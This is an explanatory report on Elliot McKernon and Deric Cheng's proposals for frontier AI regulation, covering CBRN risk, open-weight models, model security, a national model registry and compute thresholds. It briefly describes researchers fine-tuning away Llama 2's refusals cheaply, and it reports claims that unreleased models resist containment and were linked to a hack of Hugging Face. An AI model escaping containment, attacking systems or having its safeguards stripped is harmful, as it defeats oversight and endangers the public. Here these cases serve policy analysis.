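# Elliot McKernon's recommendations for closing gaps in frontier AI regulation

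## The regulatory reviews and the gaps they found most dangerous

Elliot McKernon is a writer and researcher who worked at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit think tank concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. In the spring of 2024, he and a colleague, Deric Cheng, compared the AI rules of the United States, the European Union and China topic by topic and noted what each government had left out. Later that year, they wrote a full proposal to address one of those gaps, the lack of a government register of powerful models. They are mainly interested in frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

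McKernon earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Manchester in 2020 and then worked as a science communicator. *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024) describes his job at Convergence as explaining the team's research to different audiences. It describes Cheng, a former engineer at Google and at a blockchain company, as the leader of the governance research. Neither biography mentions legal training, and the reviews are closer to annotated summaries of the law than to legal analysis.

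McKernon's page on the forum LessWrong lists four relevant posts under his name alone. Three follow British policy: *Update on the UK AI Taskforce and AI Safety Summit* (2023), *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* (2023) and *The new UK government's stance on AI safety* (2024). The fourth, *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* (2024), summarises Chinese law. He and Cheng wrote nine topic reviews between 11 March and 10 May 2024. They cover incident reporting, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do or how safe it is), model registries, disclosure, discrimination, cybersecurity, open-source models, the structure of regulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. The joint report of 28 May 2024 collects all nine.

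Most of the opinion in the reviews is in passages headed "Convergence's Analysis", where Cheng and McKernon write for the organisation. These passages are evidence of views they shared with their employer. McKernon's personal view is clearest in his solo posts, especially the one from October 2023. He thought it a shame that Britain's AI taskforce and the coming summit at Bletchley Park did not address existential risk, and he wanted experts and ministers to acknowledge that risk in public.

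According to Convergence Analysis (2024), the report gives the background to each topic, reviews the relevant legal text in the US, the EU and China, and then analyzes the gaps and sets out expectations for the next one to five years. It covers those three jurisdictions because nearly all leading AI companies and infrastructure fall under one of them. The method is good at finding duties that are missing from the law, but much less good at finding legal duties that nobody enforces. For his post on China, McKernon relied on other people's translations and struggled to find any information on how officials had applied the deepfake rules.

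The reviews do not rank the gaps, so any ranking has to come from their wording, which varies a good deal. Cheng and McKernon say that reducing CBRN risk should be "a top global priority". They report deep disagreement about open-source models and expect the potential harm to grow. They also expect cybersecurity breaches but doubt that new law would change much. They found no registry designed for frontier models and no duty to report near misses (incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not). In Convergence Analysis' *AI Safety Evaluations* (2024), they found that governments lacked the expertise to test models on their own.

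### Three ways of regulating, and what became of the laws

The main finding of Cheng and McKernon's *Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations* (Convergence Analysis, 2024) is that the EU, China and the US classify AI by different properties. The EU classifies it by the risk of its use, China by the type of algorithm, and the US by the amount of computation used to train it. The US also has export controls on advanced chips.

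Each choice leaves a gap. A law organised around uses does not easily cover a general model, which may be dangerous before anyone puts it to a listed use. EU legislators had to add separate provisions for such models in 2022, after the first draft. Computation is a rough guide to capability, because better algorithms and data also make models stronger. China's generative AI rules apply only to services for the public, as McKernon noted in his post on China, so they do not cover a company that keeps a powerful model for internal use.

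Executive Order 14110, the American law at the centre of the 2024 reviews, is no longer in force. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and it required developers to tell the Commerce Department about security measures and safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Cheng and McKernon warned that a new president could easily repeal such an order, and President Trump did so in January 2025. The *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* describes its replacement, Executive Order 14179, as a turn towards removing regulatory barriers and away from managing biosecurity risks. A June 2026 order then called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that this arrangement amounts to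 licensing in practice.

Binding American rules now come mainly from the states. Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required the large developers it covers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Governor Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones like these, which mirror what companies already did, became law. CSIS also notes that the federal government wants a national framework that would override the state laws.

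The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and regulates other uses less strictly. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier if a model poses "systemic risk". According to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

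China had three sets of rules when McKernon reviewed them, covering recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other generated media (2022), and generative AI services (2023). Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess their own security and file their algorithms with the government. Cheng and McKernon expected a comprehensive AI law in late 2024, but it did not appear that year, and the government kept adding narrower rules. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* describes a further set that took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules give app stores a review role and allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and actual harm results. They also include the power to suspend a service, which is a far greater threat to a large AI company than a fine of that size.

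### Chemical and biological weapons

McKernon and Cheng use their strongest language in Convergence Analysis' *AI and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Hazards* (2024). They write that CBRN hazards are arguably the "most immediate path for AI to lead to catastrophic harm" and judge current and near-future regulation "wholly insufficient".

McKernon and Cheng's argument is mostly about biology. In their scenario, an AI model helps someone with little expertise design or choose a dangerous pathogen. A company that makes DNA to order then produces the material and ships it, in many cases with no legal duty to check what it is sending or to whom. McKernon and Cheng thought this combination could plausibly lead to the release of an unprecedented pandemic pathogen within a decade, by accident or on purpose. They called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, and for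 binding safety and security requirements on AI models.

One advantage of screening, which they do not spell out, is that it applies whether the buyer used a commercial chatbot, a foreign model or a stolen one, because it happens at the point where a design becomes a physical thing. But screening software compares orders with known sequences of concern, so a sufficiently new design may pass.

In the nuclear part of their review, McKernon and Cheng fear that governments will put poorly understood AI systems into the chain of command for nuclear weapons or use them to help run power plants. They cite Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a retaliatory strike automatically. They found no binding limits on such uses, only proposals, including a letter from Senator Mitt Romney that favoured licences for powerful AI intended for nuclear or biological work. They say little about AI helping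 anyone to build a bomb.

McKernon and Cheng say that AI had already "demonstrably" lowered the barrier to both chemical and biological weapons. In their best example, which is chemical, researchers took a model that predicted toxicity so that drug developers could avoid it, and reversed the goal. In under six hours the model generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX and unknown compounds that it scored as deadlier. McKernon and Cheng credit a Swiss government institute, but the work came from an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which prepared it for a conference that the institute ran. Nobody made any of the molecules. The experiment is alarming evidence of what specialists could do with specialist software, but it is weak evidence about novices, who would still have to obtain the ingredients and carry out the synthesis safely.

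For chatbots, the review's background section undercuts the claim. McKernon and Cheng call the biological risks "still unlikely with today's cutting-edge LLMs" there and cite two studies, by RAND and OpenAI, that found no clear advantage over an ordinary internet search. In RAND's exercise, teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI gave tasks on creating a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. McKernon had reported a similar view from Bletchley in November 2023, where participants agreed that models like GPT-4 made biochemical weapon design "slightly easier".

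Both studies tested planning and knowledge, but building a weapon also takes laboratory skill. To test that skill, Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. The trial could not have detected a small effect on completing the core set, the outcome that matters most, because so few people in either group finished.

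The models in that trial are now well over a year old, and developers rate their newer ones as more dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic (September 2026) treated that model as reaching the lower of two company thresholds, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. These ratings are company decisions about which precautions to apply, not measurements of how many more people could build a weapon.

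"Demonstrably already" was too strong in May 2024, at least for people without training. McKernon and Cheng also claimed that the barrier would fall further in the near future. That claim has held up better, and it is the one their recommendation depends on, because screening takes years to set up and a government that waits for a trial with a clearly positive result will start late.

By August 2025, the United States was further from mandatory DNA screening than when McKernon and Cheng asked for it. In the 2023 order, Biden told the White House science office to write a framework encouraging DNA suppliers to screen their orders. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers who followed it. This requirement only ever applied to purchases made with public money, so private buyers could still use other suppliers. The office published the framework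 in April 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version.

The EU has instead addressed CBRN risks through rules on AI models. McKernon and Cheng found only a passing mention of these risks in the AI Act's preamble and no specific binding requirement. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice now lists CBRN among the risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding.

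### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People often loosely call such models open-source. In *Open-Source AI* (Convergence Analysis, 2024), McKernon and Cheng point out that openness is a spectrum, since a developer can release the weights while withholding the training data and code, as Meta did with Llama 2. They could not tell whether Llama 2 counted as open-source under the EU AI Act.

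The danger they describe is that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did this to Llama 2. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, said that a few hundred examples were enough and that removing the refusals from even the largest version cost around $200. The model stayed just as useful afterwards. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or see what people do with the copies.

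But closed models were hardly secure at the time either. In his July 2024 post, McKernon reported on the first model tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute found that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that every model it tested was highly vulnerable to basic tricks for getting round refusals. Still, a company that serves a model over the internet can repair a weakness, watch for misuse and ban users, while nobody can do this for weights that have been downloaded.

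Defenders of openness make two main arguments. Public access lets outsiders find faults that a company would miss or hide, and it stops a few firms from holding all the power and wealth that AI may bring. More than 1,800 people signed a statement by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calling the idea that tight proprietary control is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst". McKernon and Cheng also mention a compromise called structured access, in which outsiders can use and study a model through a controlled connection without holding the weights. This would satisfy many researchers, but it wouldn't address objections to the company's control.

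The EU legislators leaned towards openness. According to McKernon and Cheng, the Act describes the benefits of open release without discussing the risks. Providers of models under a free licence, with public weights, need not draw up the usual technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models face the full set of duties. The gap is therefore limited to models that fall below the systemic-risk line but may become dangerous once someone has modified them.

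In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) goes further, arguing that open-source AI should meet the same legal standards as any other AI, with a narrow protection for research. He objects mainly to unlawful conduct and environmental damage, and he doubts that open models have reduced the big companies' dominance at all. If he is right about that, one of the two arguments for openness fails.

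Chinese law did not mention open-source models between 2019 and 2023. The joint review interpreted this to mean that such models had neither privileges nor extra duties. In his own post, McKernon quoted a more worrying interpretation from the policy analyst Qiheng Chen, who thought the omission might leave someone who only publishes a model with the same responsibilities as a company running a service.

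McKernon and Cheng propose no remedy here, concluding that nobody agrees on the right balance and that the disagreement will probably last. Biden's order had asked for a study of the question, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, delivered in July 2024. The agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

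### Securing the models

Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that only the thief benefits. Cheng and McKernon thought it "highly likely" that a prominent laboratory would soon suffer a data breach involving a frontier model. But in Convergence Analysis' *Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Models* (2024), they concluded that legal security mandates would probably not make much difference.

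Cheng and McKernon's first reason was that AI companies already want to protect their models, their most valuable property, and employ large security teams to do so. Their second was that governments have a poor record of enforcement. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to take "appropriate" security measures, a standard so vague that regulators have to argue it case by case, and they often act only after a breach. Cheng and McKernon acknowledged that enforcement might be easier for frontier models, since only a handful of companies make them.

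The argument about incentives is the weaker of the two. A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, which do not include the harm a stolen model might do to others. It may spend enough to keep out a commercial rival but far less than it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service. Cheng and McKernon also predict a breach themselves, which is hard to reconcile with their confidence in the companies' motives.

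Their doubts about enforcement deserve more weight, though other industries show that a government can do better than the GDPR. RAND examined seven American security regimes, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed government, industry and cybersecurity experts to find approaches that AI companies could use. Nuclear regulators can inspect a plant before anything goes wrong. Neither the EU nor California has gone that far for AI. The EU Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure an "adequate" level of protection, a term as open to dispute as the GDPR's "appropriate". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security.

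## Designing a national registry of frontier models

To enforce rules on powerful AI models, a government has to know which models exist and who is responsible for them. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that officials knew only what companies chose to disclose. They proposed a model registry, a government database in which developers must enter qualifying AI models and specified facts about them. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 would describe them confidentially to a government office, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

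The essay, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, left most of the details open. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) supplies them in a proposal of about sixty pages. McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Cheng wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, the lead author of the Carnegie essay. Hadfield's two co-authors on that essay also helped.

Under McKernon's recommendations, the registry would serve four purposes. Officials could monitor what the leading models can do and forecast where the technology is heading. They could enforce the law more easily, because each entry would tie a model to a legal entity that a regulator can contact, fine or sue. They could write later rules for particular kinds of model, such as open-weight models or those with capabilities in biology. Running the database would also give civil servants some of the technical expertise now concentrated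 in industry.

Other industries already register their products. Drug makers in the US list their factories and products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products that contain nuclear material. These examples show that registration is a normal requirement for risky industries. They are weaker support for registration on its own, because the FDA can also refuse to approve a drug and the EU can restrict a dangerous chemical, while the proposed AI registry would include no such powers.

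### What a developer would have to do

The developer first checks whether a model qualifies. A model qualifies if it exceeds any one of several limits on training compute, training data or size. The compute limit is lower for models that specialise in dangerous fields.

The developer must then register the model before giving the public access to it, either directly or through an API. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but thought the entries would be less reliable, because a developer cannot report a model's abilities or total compute before finishing it. Developers also build many versions that they never release, and outsiders can start looking for ways to misuse a model only once it is public.

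Most of the entry consists of facts the developer already has.

| Subject | What the developer reports | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Revenue, ownership and major clients, unless a government wants them |
| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the weights, training data or code | Nothing specified |
| Size and compute | Total parameters, and the average number active for a given input; all training compute, including fine-tuning | Nothing specified |
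| Training data | Amount and type, such as text, video or genetic data | Source and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, notable innovations | Detail that would let a rival copy the model |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Any required level of protection |
| Purpose | Intended use and major alternative uses, in plain language | A full list of possible uses |

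Developers would also give broad figures on their hardware, the results of any tests they had chosen to run, and their plans for monitoring the model after release.

The proposal's summary lists the provenance of training data among the registry's contents, but the detailed recommendation leaves out the data's source and copyright status, at least initially. McKernon and colleagues expected companies to fight a requirement to disclose these details, which could expose them to lawsuits, and did not want the dispute to delay the registry. On this point they ask for less than the EU, which requires companies to summarize their training data.

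The proposal requires reported compute to be within 10% of an independent assessment, but it doesn't assign anyone to make that assessment. It mentions audits only as something a registry might make possible later. Until then, officials would mostly have to trust developers' figures.

Developers would confirm or correct each registry entry twice a year. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would put companies under constant pressure while providing little extra safety information, and that yearly updates would leave the registry out of date because the field moves so fast.

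McKernon recommends that national governments run the registry because a city or state would struggle to impose the necessary fines and to police the companies that buy AI services. California has since shown, with SB 53, that a state can bind the leading developers if enough of them have their headquarters there. McKernon also wants government officials to do the work rather than contractors, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as warnings. Outsourcing would also deprive the government of the expertise it hopes to gain. Finally, McKernon recommends that countries make their registries compatible so that developers do not have to repeat the same paperwork.

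Only approved officials would see most of the registry. The public could search for a model to learn whether its developer had registered it. The rest would be confidential because it contains trade secrets, and because test results could show criminals what a model can help them do. McKernon and colleagues also expect a confidential registry to be quicker to set up, partly because it would face "less public scrutiny". That seems a poor reason for secrecy, especially without auditors, since outside researchers and journalists might spot a false entry that officials had missed. Confidentiality also depends on the government's security. McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

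### Who would enforce it

The main pressure on developers would come from their customers. Any business that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it. To make checking easy, officials would run a public search page, give each model a unique identifier and issue certificates and a logo. Businesses might get six to twelve months to prepare. After that, a company that used an unregistered model would face a fine proportional to the scale of its use and, for large companies, to annual turnover. The duty would also cover individuals, but McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot and are more interested in the makers of phones, search engines and other software.

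Fining customers who use unregistered models takes fewer inspectors than direct enforcement, because those customers have their own reason to demand proof of registration. It also puts pressure on foreign developers whom a regulator may be unable to punish, since local businesses could not lawfully use their unregistered models. The scheme is harder to apply to open-weight models. A company buying an AI service can insist on a contract guaranteeing that the model is registered or too small to qualify, but someone who downloads the weights for free may have no such guarantee and no way to find out how much compute was used in training.

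Developers who failed to register would also face fines, either a percentage of annual turnover or a fixed daily amount, with heavier penalties for serious or repeated violations. McKernon and colleagues prefer a percentage because a fixed sum that would ruin a small academic team would be negligible for a large company. They cite the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover, but don't set a figure themselves.

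### New versions of registered models

Developers revise their models often, and requiring a full entry for every revision would burden everyone involved. The FDA lets a manufacturer register different strengths of the same drug together, and McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly group related models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the most capable earlier version by, for example, 20% in size, training compute or training data, or if it did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would only report its name. Every model in a family would have to meet the requirements for its most capable member, which would discourage companies from putting all their models into one family.

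If a developer registers a model that took 2×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, the limit for a name-only report on its successor is 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP. A successor trained with 15% more compute (2.3×10²⁶ FLOP) is below the limit, so the developer reports only its name, but one trained with 25% more (2.5×10²⁶ FLOP) needs a full entry.

A developer could avoid this requirement by moving in small steps. Five successive 15% increases would roughly double a model family's compute, from 2×10²⁶ to about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, none of the five needs a full entry. If it has to compare each version with the last one that had a full entry, the second increase requires a new filing because compute is then 32% above the starting point. The proposal refers to the "previously most capable model", which fits the first reading better, so a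 law would need to specify the second.

The half-yearly updates partly solve this problem. A family's entry is supposed to describe its most capable version, so an honest developer would correct the compute figure within six months even if no single release had required a full entry. But officials might learn about the doubling only after the public had access to the model, which registration before release is meant to prevent.

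The rule also misses most of the gains from better algorithms. McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, two months of progress in methods helps about as much as 20% more compute, yet only the extra compute would trigger a full entry. A test of dangerous abilities could detect these gains, but McKernon and colleagues concede that reliable tests do not exist yet.

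Its other safeguard is that a model released more than two years after the developer first registered the family must start a new family. By then, on the same estimate, a given amount of compute would be about eight times as effective, so a shorter limit would make more sense. Under the proposal, a new version would also need a full entry, whatever its size, after a set period, for example three years from initial registration. If both periods run from the same date, the three-year limit has no effect, because a version released that late would already have to start a new family.

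### Models the public never sees

Registration at public release has aged worse than any other choice in the proposal. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that it is "certainly plausible" for a model to cause harm before release, for example if its developer lost control of it during testing or if someone stole the weights. In the long term they want regulators to see models during development, as they do with clinical trials and nuclear plants. They didn't propose this for now because it would need much more government infrastructure and cooperation from companies. They also thought of unreleased models largely as experiments, like the GPT-3 models that OpenAI never offered to the public.

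By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills's Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills's more than two dozen sources claimed that the models are difficult or impossible to contain in tests, which outsiders cannot easily check. The evidence that such models exist and matter is better. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased AI. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

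The proposed registry would not contain models that developers keep to themselves. Its main means of enforcement, which relies on customers checking that a model is registered, would not work on these models either, because they have no customers. If companies permanently hold back their best models, officials will have detailed records only of their less capable ones. It's unclear whether a limited preview would require registration, because a few trusted partners may not count as "members of the public".

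Some other rules and proposals go further than the registry. Biden's 2023 order covered planned and ongoing training, so its timing was stricter. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The registry could close part of the gap with little extra work by extending the name-only report. A developer would report a qualifying model's name when it started using the model for its own work, and file the full entry before release.

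### Registration or licensing

McKernon and colleagues would not let officials refuse to register a model for failing a test or falling short of a standard. They think licensing suits mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know how to reduce them. In 2024, safety tests, security standards and incident reporting for AI were all immature. A licensing office would have slowed releases and provoked the companies while enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well.

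They deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but their list of things it could later support includes licences, restrictions on who may use the most powerful models, and mandatory off switches. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime and now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. China's government already had extensive censorship powers, so its example is a poor guide for countries where companies can challenge officials in independent courts.

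The United States adopted something close to licensing without a registry. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made early government access to models voluntary and disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

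The Center for American Progress, on the political left, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, makes much the same charge in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. The administration has avoided that test by calling its framework voluntary. It has also kept the text secret, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves even the range of models it covers unclear.

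These events partly support the case against licensing. Officials intervened before anyone had agreed on a public standard, and companies could not know in advance what would satisfy them. But the events also show the weakness of a registry that gives officials no power to act. If a developer filed test results showing that its new model could break into well-defended networks, it could still release the model the next day, because the proposal sets no waiting period. A government alarmed by the filing would probably use whatever other law was available, as the Commerce Department did. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the use of powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. A narrow legal power to delay a release, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would be better than a registry alone or the present arrangement.

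At least one leading company now supports creating such a power. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Its chief executive went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

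Amodei's measures would cover the internal models that the registry misses and let officials act on their findings. They would also depend on good tests, so the objection from 2024 still applies. A market leader's call for regulation deserves some wariness, because compliance costs can keep out new competitors. Anthropic's June plan would mostly avoid this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

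### Registries that governments run today

No government is known to run a registry like the one McKernon and colleagues proposed in 2024. Of existing registries, China's is the oldest, and Convergence Analysis judged it the most comprehensive in 2024. Providers must submit a basic filing with their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The filing does not include the technical details listed in the 2024 proposal. China uses the registry mainly to control what recommendation and generative systems show Chinese users.

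The EU's AI Act comes closer, covering much of what the proposed registry would contain. It provides for a database of high-risk systems that is mostly a contact directory, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models go further. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing a compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including the model's architecture, size and training compute, and hand it over on request. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. However, the Commission has to ask for many of the details, and the rules are aimed at models meant for the European market.

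The US federal reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. Federal agencies may keep some record of the models they see under the voluntary framework, but they have not published one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York among the states with frontier AI laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggested that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would give officials in several states a shared set of records without action by Congress.

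The check on business users is largely untried. The nearest equivalent, in the EU AI Act, applies to public authorities but not to private companies. It bars these authorities from using a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database.

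## Compute thresholds and uncertainty about timing

A registry of frontier models needs a rule for which models to include. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to base it on each model's capabilities, but they judged the capability tests available in 2024 inadequate. Until better tests exist, they would use training compute, the amount of training data and model size, all of which a developer can measure.

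These quantities can serve as proxies for capability because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between them and a model's performance. Raising any one of the three makes a model more capable, and raising all three in the right proportions helps more. Compute is especially convenient for a regulator because frontier training needs a lot of specialised hardware, and a developer can calculate the total from its hardware and the length of the training run.

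In the paper's example, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data (in text, a token is a word or part of one)
- at least 10¹² active parameters
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a high-risk field or someone has shown that it lowers the barrier to entering one

The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biology, cybersecurity, and an AI's ability to copy or improve itself.

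McKernon and colleagues chose these thresholds to exclude every model released before January 2024 but cover the next generation. They cite estimates that, to that point, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had the largest training run, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had the largest training set, at 1.6×10¹³ tokens.

The data and size conditions cover unusual models that the compute condition would miss. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, a model trained on 10¹⁴ tokens stays under 10²⁶ FLOP only if it has fewer than about 170 billion active parameters, so the data condition matters for fairly small models trained on a very large number of tokens. The size condition matters for very large models trained on fewer than about 1.7×10¹³ tokens.

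The last condition is very broad because the registry would apply the 10²³ figure to all five fields, while Biden's 2023 order used it only for biological models. It would cover a model that predicts whether drugs are toxic, if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP. It would also cover a general chatbot of modest size once someone had shown that it made cyberattacks easier, since even GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train. The paper doesn't say who would have to show this, or how.

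### How a threshold ages

McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given standard every eight to nine months. Between their paper's publication in September 2024 and December 2026, a nine-month rate gives three halvings, which reduces 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.25×10²⁵. An eight-month rate reduces it to just under 10²⁵. A developer could therefore match the weakest model that the compute condition was meant to catch with about a tenth of the compute, and might not have to register the new model.

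This estimate is rough. The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023 and gave a range of about five to 14 months. Over 27 months, that range puts the modern equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP between about 2.4×10²⁴ and 2.6×10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gains it could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that this switch helps large models more than small ones. If that is right, the 10²³ threshold for specialised models has probably become outdated more slowly than the general one.

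After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it useful, a stage called post-training. McKernon and colleagues noted that this stage usually took far less compute than the initial training but could change a model's behaviour disproportionately, and they proposed counting it in the total. Developers now use much more compute for post-training. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training. By that estimate, ranking the two models by total compute would place the weaker one higher.

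None of the conditions counts the compute a model uses when it runs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in the same month as the registry paper, and showed that the model's results improved when it spent longer reasoning before it answered. Two customers can now get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how much they pay for each answer. Only a test with a stated budget would reveal that difference.

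McKernon and colleagues conclude that officials will have to revise the criteria continually, and should replace or supplement them with tests as the tests improve. They give no timetable or formula, and they don't say whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. That choice is difficult because two of the paper's aims now conflict. Its concern with dangerous capabilities better suits a registry of models that could do serious harm, which would mean lowering the threshold as methods improve and requiring more and more developers to register. Its promise of a light burden better suits a registry of only the few models at the frontier, which would mean raising the threshold as the leading companies build larger ones.

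### Thresholds in current law

Biden's order set a threshold of around 10²⁶ FLOP, and the EU AI Act set one of 10²⁵. McKernon and colleagues mistakenly give the higher figure for both.

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed registry | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | Meeting any of the other criteria is also enough | Registration before public release |
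| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | Presumption of systemic risk, with heavier duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety framework, from January 2027 |

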